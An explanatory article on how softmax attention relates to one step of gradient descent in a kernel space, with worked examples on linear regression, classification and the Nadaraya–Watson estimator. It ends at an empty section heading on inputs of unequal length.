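# Softmax attention as one step of gradient descent in a kernel space: what the approximation gets right and where trained transformers depart from it

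## What are in-context learning, softmax attention and kernels?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to make better predictions from examples in its input, without changing its weights. It first drew interest in large language models, which are transformers, networks built largely from layers of attention. Attention is an operation that combines information from different positions in the input. Since the weights stay fixed, any learning has to happen in the computation that turns the input into an output. One account is that an attention layer carries out a step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data, on the examples in the input. The formula for a simplified kind of attention exactly matches the formula for such a step. The formula for softmax attention, the kind used in practical transformers, almost matches it if the step takes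 place in a space of functions defined by a kernel.

### Learning from the input

Suppose a model receives the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (4, 12), followed by the number 5. The sensible answer is 15. If the pairs were (1, −1), (2, −2) and (4, −4), the sensible answer would be −5. The model has to use the pairs to get both right, and doing so is called in-context learning. The n labelled examples (x_i, y_i) form the context, and the new input x, whose label the model must predict, is the query point. In-weights learning instead relies on what the model's weights already store, as when a model names the capital of France.

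Researchers who study in-context learning design tasks that a model can't solve by recalling answers from training. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) place inputs on a sphere, divide the sphere into classes, and redraw the division for every context, so the same point can belong to class 1 in one context and class 2 in the next.

A transformer takes its input as a list of vectors, the tokens. In the usual experimental layout each context token joins an input to its label, [x_i, y_i], and the query token carries zero where its label would go, [x, 0]. For classification the label is a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two-dimensional inputs and two classes, A and B, a very small context might look like this:

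- (1, 0, 1, 0), a point at (1, 0) in class A
- (0, 1, 0, 1), a point at (0, 1) in class B
- (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), the query point, with its label blank

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) uses the same arrangement, with a single number as the label. This arrangement is a real simplification, because in ordinary text an example and its label occupy separate tokens, and a language model has to pair them before it can do anything like the computation described below.

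### One attention head

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, introduce attention by analogy with a database of keys and values. A query goes in, and out comes a blend of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. An attention head is one unit of this kind (a layer may contain several), and it has four weight matrices. Write t_i for the i-th context token and t for the query token. Three of the matrices produce a query vector, a key for each context token, and a value for each context token:

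q = W_Q t,  k_i = W_K t_i,  v_i = W_V t_i

The score of context token i is the dot product s_i = q·k_i. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights, and the fourth matrix maps the result to the output:

output = W_O Σ_i s_i v_i

Softmax attention exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum:

output = W_O Σ_i [exp(s_i/√D) / Σ_j exp(s_j/√D)] v_i

Here D is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The factor √D is there for numerical reasons. Zhang and colleagues explain that the dot product of two vectors with D independent entries of mean zero and variance one has variance D, and dividing by √D brings the variance back to one. The softmax denominator makes the weights add up to one, so the head computes a weighted average of the values. Without it, the formula becomes exponential attention, whose weights are exp(score). Much of the theory uses this intermediate case.

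The sums above run over the context only. The query token has a blank label, so it adds nothing to the labels in the numerator, but its own exp(score) would enlarge the softmax denominator, and Cheng and colleagues mask it out. A classifier also applies a softmax at the end to turn the numbers in the label positions into probabilities. This softmax is separate from attention and is present even when the attention is linear.

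If W_Q and W_K pass on only the location part of each token, and W_V and W_O pass on only the label part, then the score depends on x·x_i, the value is y_i, and the head predicts with a weighted sum of the context labels. If the matrices are also scaled so that the exponent equals x·x_i, the three tokens listed above give exponents of 0.8 for the class A point and 0.6 for the class B point.

| Attention | Weight on A, B | Weight on A, B with W_K ten times larger |
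|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80, 0.60 | 8, 6 |
| Exponential | 2.23, 1.82 | 2981, 403 |
| Softmax | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.88, 0.12 |

Enlarging W_K does not change the ratio between the linear weights. In the other two rows, it changes how much more weight the head gives the nearer point, an effect that can be described in terms of kernels.

### Kernels and their feature spaces

A kernel is a similarity function k(x, x') that equals an inner product of feature vectors, k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). The function φ is its feature map. For two-dimensional inputs take k(x, x') = (x·x')². Multiplying out gives

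(x₁x₁' + x₂x₂')² = x₁²x₁'² + x₂²x₂'² + 2x₁x₂x₁'x₂'

which is the inner product of φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) with φ(x'). For x = (1, 2) and x' = (3, 1), the dot product is 5 and its square is 25. The feature vectors are (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), and their inner product is 9 + 4 + 12, again 25. The first route never needed the three features, and this is the whole attraction: an algorithm that uses only inner products can work in the feature space without ever writing φ down. A linear function of the features can meanwhile be curved in the original inputs. The weights (1, 1, 0), for example, give x₁² + x₂², so a flat boundary in feature space is a circle in the plane.

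Not every similarity function has a feature map. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the standard condition, positive semidefiniteness, which requires the double sum Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) to be nonnegative for any points x_i and any numbers α_i. If k has a feature map φ, this sum is the squared length of the combined feature vector Σ_i α_i φ(x_i), so it cannot be negative. For example, suppose two points each have similarity 1 to themselves and 2 to each other. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −1, the sum is 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −2, so no feature vectors could produce those similarities. A symmetric function that satisfies the condition always has a feature map.

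Each kernel also determines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). For (x·x')², the space contains only the functions ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂. Fixing one argument of a kernel at a point x_i and letting the other vary gives a function, k(x_i, ·). The RKHS consists of weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, and the inner product of k(x_i, ·) with k(x_j, ·) is k(x_i, x_j). *Notes on Kernel Methods* (Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois et al., 2025) describes the members of one such space as combinations of "Gaussian bumps".

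What makes the space useful is the reproducing property,

f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩

The value of f at x is the inner product of f with the bump at x. In the quadratic example, f has weights w on the three features and the bump at x has weights φ(x), so their inner product is w·φ(x), which equals f(x).

### The exponential and Gaussian kernels

Two kernels matter for softmax attention: the exponential kernel, exp(x·x'/σ²), and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−x'‖²/2σ²). The kernel width σ sets how near a context point must be to influence the prediction. Two points on the unit circle 60 degrees apart lie at distance 1. Their Gaussian similarity is 0.61 when σ = 1, 0.14 when σ = 0.5, and about four millionths when σ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of width by smoothing 40 noisy points from a wavy curve with Gaussian weights. A narrower kernel gives a rougher estimate but follows local variation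 more closely.

The squared distance ‖x−x'‖² equals ‖x‖² + ‖x'‖² − 2x·x'. If every input has length one, the Gaussian kernel is therefore the exponential kernel times the constant exp(−1/σ²). Dragutinović and colleagues assume unit length throughout, citing layer normalisation, a rescaling of vectors that most transformers include. Layer normalisation makes the assumption reasonable but does not guarantee it, because the vectors that enter the scores have also been multiplied by W_Q and W_K.

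The weight matrices set the kernel's width. If the exponent is β·(x·x_i), then σ² = 1/β, so multiplying W_K by ten in the table narrowed the kernel from σ = 1 to about 0.32.

Both functions are kernels. *Mathematics of Data Science* derives the Gaussian case from Bochner's theorem, which uses Fourier transforms to characterise kernels that depend only on x − x'. The exponential function is then a kernel too, because it is the Gaussian kernel times g(x)g(x') with g(x) = exp(‖x‖²/2σ²), and the numbers α_i in the condition above can absorb the extra factors. Unlike (x·x')², neither has a feature map with finitely many entries. The softmax weights are not a kernel, because the weight on x_i depends on every other context point through the softmax denominator.

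### Gradient descent on a function

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a list of weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the learning rate. To descend on a function, drop the list of weights and treat f itself as the thing to adjust. A loss still assigns f a number, for instance the sum of ½(f(x_i) − y_i)² over the context. What needs care is the direction. "Fastest" means the greatest change in loss for a change in f of a given size, and functions have no size until somebody chooses an inner product. The RKHS supplies one. A different kernel gives a different gradient for the same loss.

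*MetaFun* (2019) sets out the calculation. The gradient of the loss L at f is the function ∇L for which a small change εh in f changes L by ε⟨∇L, h⟩, to first order. The simplest quantity that depends on f is its value at one context point, f(x_i). Changing f by εh changes that value by εh(x_i), which equals ε⟨h, k(x_i, ·)⟩ by the reproducing property, so the gradient of f(x_i) with respect to f is k(x_i, ·). This function is a bump centred at x_i, and adding a multiple of it raises f(x_i) more than any other change of the same norm. It also raises f at neighbouring points, over a distance set by the kernel width.

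A loss on the context depends on f only through its values at the context points, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of these bumps. One step of descent, called a kernel gradient step, adds a multiple of k(x_i, ·) to f for each context point. For squared error, as in *Scalable Statistical Inference in Non-parametric Least Squares* (2023), the multiple is proportional to the current error at x_i. With the plain dot product as kernel, this reduces to ordinary gradient descent on the weights of a linear function. *LUCID* (2026), which proposes a modified attention mechanism, similarly treats attention without the softmax denominator as gradient descent in the RKHS of an exponential kernel.

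"Gradient descent" can refer to two different processes here. Engineers train a transformer by gradient descent on W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, over a great many contexts. The kernel gradient step, if it happens, happens later, during a single pass through the trained network. It changes a function f that exists only implicitly, in the layer's predictions, and leaves the matrices unchanged.

### Can compute, learns to compute, uses

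"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The claim that softmax attention performs a step of gradient descent can mean that a layer is able to compute that step. One proves this by writing down suitable matrices and checking the algebra. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It shows that, with certain parameters, successive softmax layers reproduce the iterations of a standard method for estimating future reward, carried out in kernel space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general theorem under which transformers can approximate ridge regression, a nearest-neighbour rule or a Bayesian average, as well as a few gradient steps. Showing that the architecture can do gradient descent is therefore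 little evidence that it uses gradient descent rather than another method. Such a theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the required weights, or that the approximation will hold for longer contexts.

A stronger claim is that trained transformers learn to implement the gradient descent step. Supporting it requires either a theorem about training or a comparison between trained models and the idealised step. Cheng and colleagues point out that many papers offer a construction but leave it unclear whether transformers learn it. The best-understood case is linear attention on linear regression, for which they report that earlier work proved that training a single layer converges to weights closely resembling the constructed ones. The similarity between the formulas for linear and softmax attention is not enough to extend that proof to softmax attention.

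Most readers probably take the claim to mean that large models use the gradient descent step. A pretrained language model has many layers and heads, is trained on text rather than pairs of points and labels, and may use context in other ways. Researchers have found that such models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A model may also recognise a familiar task from the examples and then answer by in-weights learning. Experiments on a one-layer network trained on points on a sphere can't show which of these methods a language model relies on, so the evidence has to come from experiments on language models.

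## How does one gradient step turn into an attention layer?

The simplest case is linear regression, in which a weight matrix W predicts the label of x as Wx. Suppose W has to fit the context, with the squared loss

L(W) = ½ Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

Its gradient is a sum of errors, each multiplied by the input at which it occurred (the superscript T turns a column vector into a row):

∇L(W) = Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

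At W = 0 the model predicts zero everywhere, so the error at x_i is just −y_i. One step with learning rate η therefore leads to

W₁ = 0 − η∇L(0) = η Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

and the prediction for the query point x is

W₁x = η Σ_i y_i (x_iᵀx) = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

The last expression is linear attention. It is a sum of the context labels, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the query point, and it contains no weight matrix. The derivation is exact, so building W₁ and applying it to x gives the same result as comparing x with every x_i and adding up the weighted labels.

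For the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6), (4, 12) and query 5, the sum of y_i x_i is 63, so the prediction is 315η, which equals the correct answer, 15, when η = 1/21. The same η gives the correct answer, −5, when the labels are −1, −2 and −4. It works for both sets of labels because 21 is the sum of the squared inputs. But in a linear attention layer, the learning rate η must be fixed before the layer receives the context. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the sum of squares is 14, so a layer with η = 1/21 would predict only two thirds of the correct value.

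### The weight matrices

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) traces the algebra to Aizerman and colleagues in 1964, decades before transformers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies it to ordinary neural networks, showing that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as attention over all its training inputs, with the error signals as values. In this case, attention is another way to describe the actual linear layer.

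von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, turned this round. In their version the examples sit in the context, the attention layer really exists, and the linear model W is the second description. They gave explicit matrices for a single head of linear attention. In a slightly simplified form, with semicolons between the rows of blocks, these are:

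| Matrix | Blocks | Result for a token [x, y] |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | [I 0; 0 0] | [x, 0] |
| W_V | [0 0; 0 I] | [0, y] |
| W_O | [0 0; 0 ηI] | multiplies the label part by η |

The score of context token i is then x·x_i, its value is [0, y_i], and the head's output for the query token is [0, η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)]. Transformers add a layer's output to its input, so the query token changes from [x, 0] to [x, W₁x], where W₁x is the prediction.

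The original matrices have the opposite sign in W_V, so the slot ends up holding minus the prediction, and a final multiplication by −1 corrects it. The minus sign is useful because the same layer also updates the context tokens. It changes their labels from y_i to y_i − W₁x_i, the error left after the step, which a further layer would need.

Many other choices of the four matrices give the same predictions. The scores depend only on the product W_KᵀW_Q, and given the scores, the output depends only on W_O W_V. In linear attention, doubling the first product and halving the second leaves every prediction unchanged, so the learning rate is not tied to any one of the four matrices.

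### Training finds the linear construction

For linear attention, there is also evidence that training produces a layer that acts like a gradient step, without anyone choosing the matrices by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on regression tasks with ten examples in ten dimensions, drawing a new linear function for every context. They compared it with one gradient step from W = 0, using the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks. The two had practically the same loss and the same predictions. Different algorithms could produce similar predictions, so they also averaged the trained matrix products with the constructed ones, after correcting for the free scale factor, and the loss stayed the same. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the layer and the gradient step got worse together.

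*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for Gaussian inputs, the construction above is a global minimum of the training loss if a matrix A replaces the identity block in the scores. The score is then xᵀA x_i. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, A is a multiple of the identity, and the best learning rate in the formula for W₁x is 1/(n + d + 1), where d is the dimension of the inputs. Otherwise, A gives less weight to the directions in which the inputs vary more, which is called a preconditioned step in optimisation theory. This is also an ordinary kernel gradient step for the kernel xᵀAx'. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that, in its setting, a layer minimises the loss if and only if its effective linear predictor is the result of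 one gradient descent step from zero.

"Optimal" here means the best that one layer of linear attention can do, which is still a crude form of regression. With ten examples in ten dimensions, and Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every dimension, the best learning rate is 1/21, and the remaining prediction error is 11/21 of the variance of the labels. Ordinary least squares would have no error, because ten noiseless examples completely determine a linear function in ten dimensions.

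*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks, which read the examples one at a time and keep a running summary, also learn the same one-step formula on this task.

### From dot products to kernels

To fit a curved function of x, replace x by its features φ(x) throughout the derivation. The model is f(x) = Wφ(x), the step from W = 0 gives W₁ = η Σ_i y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ, and the prediction becomes

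f₁(x) = η Σ_i y_i φ(x_i)·φ(x) = η Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x)

The kernel gradient step in the RKHS gives the same formula. At f = 0 the error at x_i is −y_i, so the step adds ηy_i k(x_i, ·) for each context point. This derivation matters for the exponential kernel because its φ has infinitely many entries, so W cannot be written as a finite matrix.

An attention layer can obtain a kernel in two ways. The first is to compute features before the attention. von Oswald and colleagues placed a small feedforward network m before a linear attention layer, which then takes a gradient step with the kernel m(x)·m(x'). They tested this on sine waves of random amplitude and phase, with ten points from each. The trained model closely resembled a feedforward network whose output layer takes one gradient step on the ten points, both before and after that step. The formula doesn't quite match their transformer, because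 its feedforward network received the labels as well as the inputs.

The other way is to build the kernel into the attention weights. For exponential attention this takes scores of x·x_i/σ², which come from dividing W_Q and W_K in the table by σ:

W_Q = W_K = [I/σ 0; 0 0]

The weights are then exp(x·x_i/σ²), the values of the exponential kernel, and the output is η Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x). The match is exact for every context and every query point. If the head divides its scores by √D, W_Q must be √D times larger to compensate. Cheng and colleagues prove the general version, in which any kernel can replace the exponential.

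The two matrix products, W_KᵀW_Q and W_O W_V, are no longer interchangeable, because the size of the scores now sets the kernel width. Training can tune the width through W_KᵀW_Q and the learning rate through W_O W_V. W_KᵀW_Q could also be a general matrix A instead of I/σ², which gives weights exp(xᵀA x_i). These weights are the values of a kernel only if A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, which the architecture does not enforce.

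Division by the softmax denominator is the one operation in softmax attention that the kernel gradient step does not contain.

### Three points on a circle

In this example, three context points lie on the unit circle at 0°, 60° and 180°, with labels 1, 0 and −1, and σ² = 0.5. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle Δ between them, so the kernel is exp(2 cos Δ). For a query at 20°, the angles to the context points are 20°, 40° and 160°. For a query at 240°, they are 120°, 180° and 60°.

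| Query | Weight on 0° (label 1) | Weight on 60° (label 0) | Weight on 180° (label −1) | Kernel sum Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 6.55 | 4.63 | 0.15 | 6.40 |
| 240° | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.72 | −2.35 |

Both signs are sensible, because the query at 20° lies close to the point labelled 1 and the one at 240° is nearest to the point labelled −1. Linear attention also gets the signs right, with sums of 1.88 and −1.00, but its weights can be negative, while exponential weights are always positive. For the query at 240°, linear attention gives the far point at 0° a weight of −0.5.

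The sums are much larger than any label because they haven't yet been multiplied by the learning rate η. Setting η = 0.138 makes the new function equal 1 at 0° and −1 at 180°, and its predictions are 0.88 at 20° and −0.32 at 240°. The Gaussian kernel would give the same sums multiplied by exp(−2), or 0.135, which a larger η can offset.

The middle point, at 60°, has a weight of 4.63 for the query at 20°, but it contributes nothing to the sum because its label is 0. The starting function already predicts 0 there, so there is no error to correct and the gradient step adds no bump at that point. However, the bump at 0° spreads, so after the step the function at 60° is 0.32 instead of 0. One step computes all its corrections from the starting function's errors, so it can't account for errors that the corrections create.

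### Classification

Language models predict tokens and train on cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. The derivation for cross-entropy has one extra term, which doesn't matter.

Let there be C classes, each with its own function f_c, all starting at zero. The output softmax turns their values into probabilities,

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_b exp(f_b(x))

where b runs over the classes. The cross-entropy loss of one example is −log p for its correct class, which equals minus the correct function's value plus log Σ_b exp(f_b(x_i)). Differentiating with respect to f_c(x_i) gives

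p_c(x_i) − y_{i,c}

where y_{i,c} is 1 if c is the correct class of x_i and 0 otherwise. This is negative for the correct class, so a descent step raises that function at x_i, and it is positive for all the others, so the step lowers them.

When all the functions are zero, every class has probability 1/C. One kernel gradient step therefore gives

f_c(x) = η Σ_i (y_{i,c} − 1/C) k(x_i, x) = η Σ_i y_{i,c} k(x_i, x) − (η/C) Σ_i k(x_i, x)

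The second sum has no c in it. It varies with the query point, but at any one query point it is the same number for every class. Subtracting a common number h from all the functions multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the output softmax by exp(−h), which cancels. The probabilities after the step are therefore exactly those obtained from

η Σ_i y_{i,c} k(x_i, x)

that is, from adding up, for each class, the kernel similarities of the context points that belong to it. The attention weights and matrices from the regression case compute this without alteration, with a label vector in place of a single number.

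The small two-class context from earlier shows the cancellation. Its exponential weights are 2.23 on the class A point and 1.82 on the class B point. With η = 1, the full gradient step gives f_A = ½(2.23 − 1.82), about 0.20, and f_B = −0.20. The attention layer gives 2.23 and 1.82. In both cases, the class A score is about 0.4 higher than the class B score, so the probability of class A is 0.60.

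For class labels written as vectors of ones and zeros, a squared-loss step from zero produces the same sum, so the formula alone can't be used to identify which loss a layer is minimizing. The updates for the two losses first differ at the second step, where the cross-entropy gradient requires the current probabilities at every context point, which are no longer all 1/C. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proves that a deeper transformer can carry out several such steps for a linear classifier on fixed features.

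### What the construction assumes

All of these derivations start from the zero function. From a different starting function f₀, one squared-loss step would predict

f₀(x) + η Σ_i (y_i − f₀(x_i)) k(x_i, x)

and the values would have to carry errors in place of labels. If f₀ is linear, f₀(x) = W₀x, the layer can manage this: von Oswald and colleagues write W₀ into W_V, which then outputs the error at each context point, and they place −W₀x in the query token's label slot beforehand. A curved f₀ is harder, since W_V can only apply a linear map, and some earlier layer would have to compute f₀(x_i). For classification the condition is milder. The starting functions need not be zero as long as they are the same for every class, because a common function cancels in the output softmax.

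Starting from zero may make little difference to performance in practice. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) builds language models of 125 million parameters with layers that take a gradient step on a linear model. With a zero start, such a layer is mathematically identical to linear attention, and both had a perplexity (a measure of text prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.23. Learning the starting weights during training gave 15.27, but the more elaborate versions of the layer would not train stably without a learned start.

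The construction also requires the value to encode the label, so each label has to share a token with its input. Von Oswald and colleagues show that if the two arrive in separate tokens, an earlier attention layer can join them by using position information to copy each label into the token before it. They trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, and its loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two, as expected if the first layer was copying. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token. Training took about ten times as long as with joined tokens, and it succeeded only when the first layer used softmax attention. This is decent evidence for a copying stage in a toy model, but each input and its label were always adjacent in these experiments.

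In a large network, the values are whatever W_V produces and need not be labels, so it is less clear what the step is fitting. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied networks with an inner model that takes gradient steps to map keys to values. They reversed the sign of every inner step, so that the inner model climbed its loss, and retrained the networks from scratch. Their language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. They attribute this to the learned values absorbing the change of sign. When a network learns its own targets, then, calling the step "descent" is partly a choice of description. This ambiguity does not arise in the regression task, because the data fix the labels and the layer's output has to match a real one.

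The remaining assumption is that the scores depend only on the inputs, which is why W_Q and W_K have zeros in their label blocks. Doubling every label in a regression context therefore doubles the prediction, as it does for a squared-loss gradient step from zero. If labels entered the scores, they would also change the attention weights, and the prediction would no longer be proportional to the labels. The assumption has theoretical support for one layer of linear attention, where the global minimum that Ahn and colleagues found has zeros in the same places, but their theorem does not cover the exponential weights of softmax attention.

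A layer with labels in its scores may still be doing gradient descent, though of another kind. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider two classes with labels 1 and −1 and give each context token the single vector z_i = y_i x_i. The last token holds a current guess θ for the weights of a linear classifier. For the loss Σ_i exp(−θ·z_i), the descent direction is

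Σ_i exp(−θ·z_i) z_i

If the scores are −θ·z_i and the values are z_i, exponential attention computes this direction, and softmax attention computes it divided by the current loss. The softmax layer therefore takes an exact gradient step in the original input space, without a kernel. It returns updated classifier weights, whereas the kernel construction returns a label. At θ = 0, all the softmax weights are equal, so the first step is proportional to Σ_i y_i x_i, the same direction as W₁.

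## What does the softmax denominator change?

A softmax head with the matrices of the exponential construction computes η Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x) / Σ_j k(x_j, x), where k is the exponential kernel. Cheng and colleagues put this beside the exact kernel gradient step and isolate the one factor that differs,

τ(x) = 1 / Σ_j k(x_j, x)

so that exponential attention predicts η Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x) and softmax attention predicts ητ(x) Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x).

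The factor is always positive, and it depends on the inputs but not on the labels. At the same kernel width, it therefore can't change the sign of a prediction. In classification, it multiplies every class's score by the same number, so it can't change which class scores highest. It changes only how large a predicted number is or how concentrated the class probabilities are.

### A learning rate for each query point

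Dragutinović and colleagues treat τ(x) as part of the learning rate. They average the loss over the n context points and use the Gaussian kernel on inputs of length one, so one step from zero gives

(η / (n·exp(1/σ²))) Σ_i y_i exp(x_i·x/σ²)

A softmax head that multiplies its labels by a constant η₀ gives

η₀ Σ_i y_i exp(x_i·x/σ²) / Σ_j exp(x_j·x/σ²)

The two agree if the learning rate is

η(X) = η₀ · n · exp(1/σ²) / Σ_j exp(x_j·x/σ²)

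which they call a context-adaptive learning rate, with X standing for the whole input. The formula is easier to read after moving exp(1/σ²) into the sum, which turns the exponentials back into Gaussian similarities. The learning rate is then η₀ divided by the average similarity between the query point and the context. If every context point coincided with the query point, the average would be 1 and the rate would be η₀. A more isolated query point gets a higher rate, up to η₀·exp(2/σ²) when the whole context lies on the opposite side of the sphere.

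A learning rate is usually chosen before the gradient step, and the step then gives a new function that can be evaluated at any point. Here every query point has its own rate, and no fixed rate can replace them. With a fixed η, the ratio between the predictions at two query points is the ratio of their kernel sums. Softmax attention multiplies that ratio by τ(x)/τ(x'), so a fixed η can match both predictions only if the two denominators are equal or a kernel sum is zero.

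Calling η(X) a learning rate is still somewhat informative, because its formula uses only the inputs and not the labels. A rate chosen after seeing the prediction would explain nothing, since for a single query point some rate can match any prediction of the right sign.

### The three points again

For the three points on the circle, with σ² = 0.5, the denominators are 11.33 at 20° and 3.22 at 240°. The softmax column below uses η₀ = 1.

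| Query | Kernel sum | Denominator | Kernel step, η = 0.138 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 6.40 | 11.33 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 240° | −2.35 | 3.22 | −0.32 | −0.73 |

The order of size reverses. The query at 20° has two close neighbours, so its denominator is large and its effective learning rate is 0.088. The query at 240° has only one context point within about 60°, and its effective learning rate is 0.31.

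Adding a second copy of the point at 60°, whose label is 0, leaves the kernel sums unchanged but raises the softmax denominators to 15.96 and 3.36. The softmax outputs shrink to 0.40 and −0.70, which are 71% and 96% of their former size. A label of 0 therefore pulls the softmax prediction towards 0, and the effect is stronger for the nearby query. Averaging the loss over the context would not reproduce this difference, because it would multiply both of the kernel step's predictions by 3/4.

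Adding 10 to every label makes the difference clearer. The softmax outputs rise by exactly 10, to 10.56 and 9.27. The kernel step, with the same η, gives 16.5 and 4.1 because it has to approximate the constant 10 with a sum of three bumps.

### A weighted average of the labels

The last result is what one would expect of an average, and softmax attention is one. Fix the query point x and look for the single number c that best fits the context labels, counting errors at nearby points more heavily:

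Q(c) = Σ_i k(x_i, x)(y_i − c)²

Setting the derivative −2 Σ_i k(x_i, x)(y_i − c) to zero gives

c = Σ_i k(x_i, x) y_i / Σ_j k(x_j, x)

This is the softmax output with η₀ = 1. Statisticians call it the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after two 1964 papers. It fits a separate constant near each query point. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) classifies the layers of sequence models by the regression problem each one solves, and derives softmax attention in this way.

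One gradient step on ½Q from c = 0, with learning rate τ(x), reaches the minimum exactly. The gradient at c = 0 is −Σ_i k(x_i, x) y_i and the second derivative is Σ_j k(x_j, x). A quadratic function is minimized in one step when the learning rate is one over the second derivative, which here is τ(x). The same formula can therefore be described in two ways, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer either. It is one step on a function f that all query points share, at a rate that varies between them, or a finished fit of one number for each query point.

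Exponential attention is a rough version of kernel regression, which fits a function in the RKHS to all the context labels at once. Kernel regression needs the inverse of the matrix of similarities between context points. Wang and colleagues obtain exponential attention by replacing this matrix with the identity, which they call a crude approximation. In the three-point example, adding the softmax denominator moves the predictions further from exact kernel regression, which predicts 0.77 at 20° and −0.32 at 240°. The single kernel step predicts 0.88 and −0.32, which is closer than softmax attention gets. One small example is weak evidence, especially as η = 0.138 was a favourable choice, but it shows that the denominator doesn't always bring predictions closer to the full kernel fit.

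*Transformer Meets Twicing* (2025) derives the Nadaraya–Watson formula from estimates of probability density. In this derivation, the denominator estimates, up to a constant, how densely the context inputs lie around the query point. The numerator is the same estimate, but with each point weighted by its label, so dividing by the denominator removes the density factor.

For classification, the score of a class is therefore η₀ times its share of the total similarity, however large or small that total is. Suppose 100 points of class A surround one query point, a single class A point lies near a second query point, and all other classes are far from both. With softmax attention, class A gets a score of about η₀ at both query points. In the kernel step, where η is fixed, its score at the first would be about 100 times its score at the second.

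Whether a lower learning rate in crowded neighbourhoods helps depends on the task. In the contexts Dragutinović and colleagues use, every class has the same number of points, however small its region of the sphere, so a crowded neighbourhood often contains several classes. The lower rate reduces confidence there, where the answer is harder, and they found a lower loss in their experiments. If the crowding came from many consistent examples of one class, there would be no such reason to reduce confidence.

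### Limits of an average

A weighted average cannot leave the range of the numbers it averages. Given the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (4, 12) and the query 5, linear attention with η = 1/21 predicts 15. No softmax weights can produce 15 from labels of at most 12. A larger η₀ would scale up this prediction, but it would scale every other prediction by the same factor. When the values are vectors, the output stays inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For class labels, the same limit caps confidence, so with five classes and η₀ = 5, no class can get a probability above 0.974.

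The softmax weights also sum to one when every context point is far from the query. If the kernel in the three-point example is narrowed to σ = 0.2, the query at 240° has a Gaussian similarity of about four millionths to its nearest context point, at 180°. One kernel gradient step with η = 1 therefore predicts almost exactly 0, the value of the starting function. Softmax attention predicts −1.00, because it depends only on relative similarity and the point at 180° is far more similar to the query than the other two. As the kernel narrows further, softmax attention turns into a nearest-neighbour rule, while the kernel step leaves the function at zero everywhere except close to the context points.

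Because softmax weights sum to one, a head in a language model cannot turn them all down when nothing in the context is relevant, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, describe a remedy that Miller proposed in 2023, which adds one to the denominator. In kernel terms, the normalizing factor becomes 1/(1 + Σ_j k(x_j, x)). This is close to 1 when all the similarities are tiny, so the head takes an ordinary kernel gradient step, but when they are large it returns an average. Pretrained models without this change often put the spare weight on a token of little relevance, called an attention sink.

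Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that softmax gives every position some weight, so in a long context many weak contributions can drown out the relevant one. Suppose one context point coincides with the query point, all the others are at right angles to it, and σ² = 0.5. The matching point has an exponential weight of 7.39, and each of the others has 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the matching point 45% of the total in a context of ten points and 0.7% in a context of a thousand.

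Santos and colleagues replace the Gaussian with kernels that are exactly zero beyond some distance, which correspond to known forms of sparse attention. With the simplest of these kernels, the weights are zero divided by zero if no context point lies within range. Their other versions avoid this by widening the kernel until it covers some points, or by anchoring it to the best match.

### Inputs of unequal length

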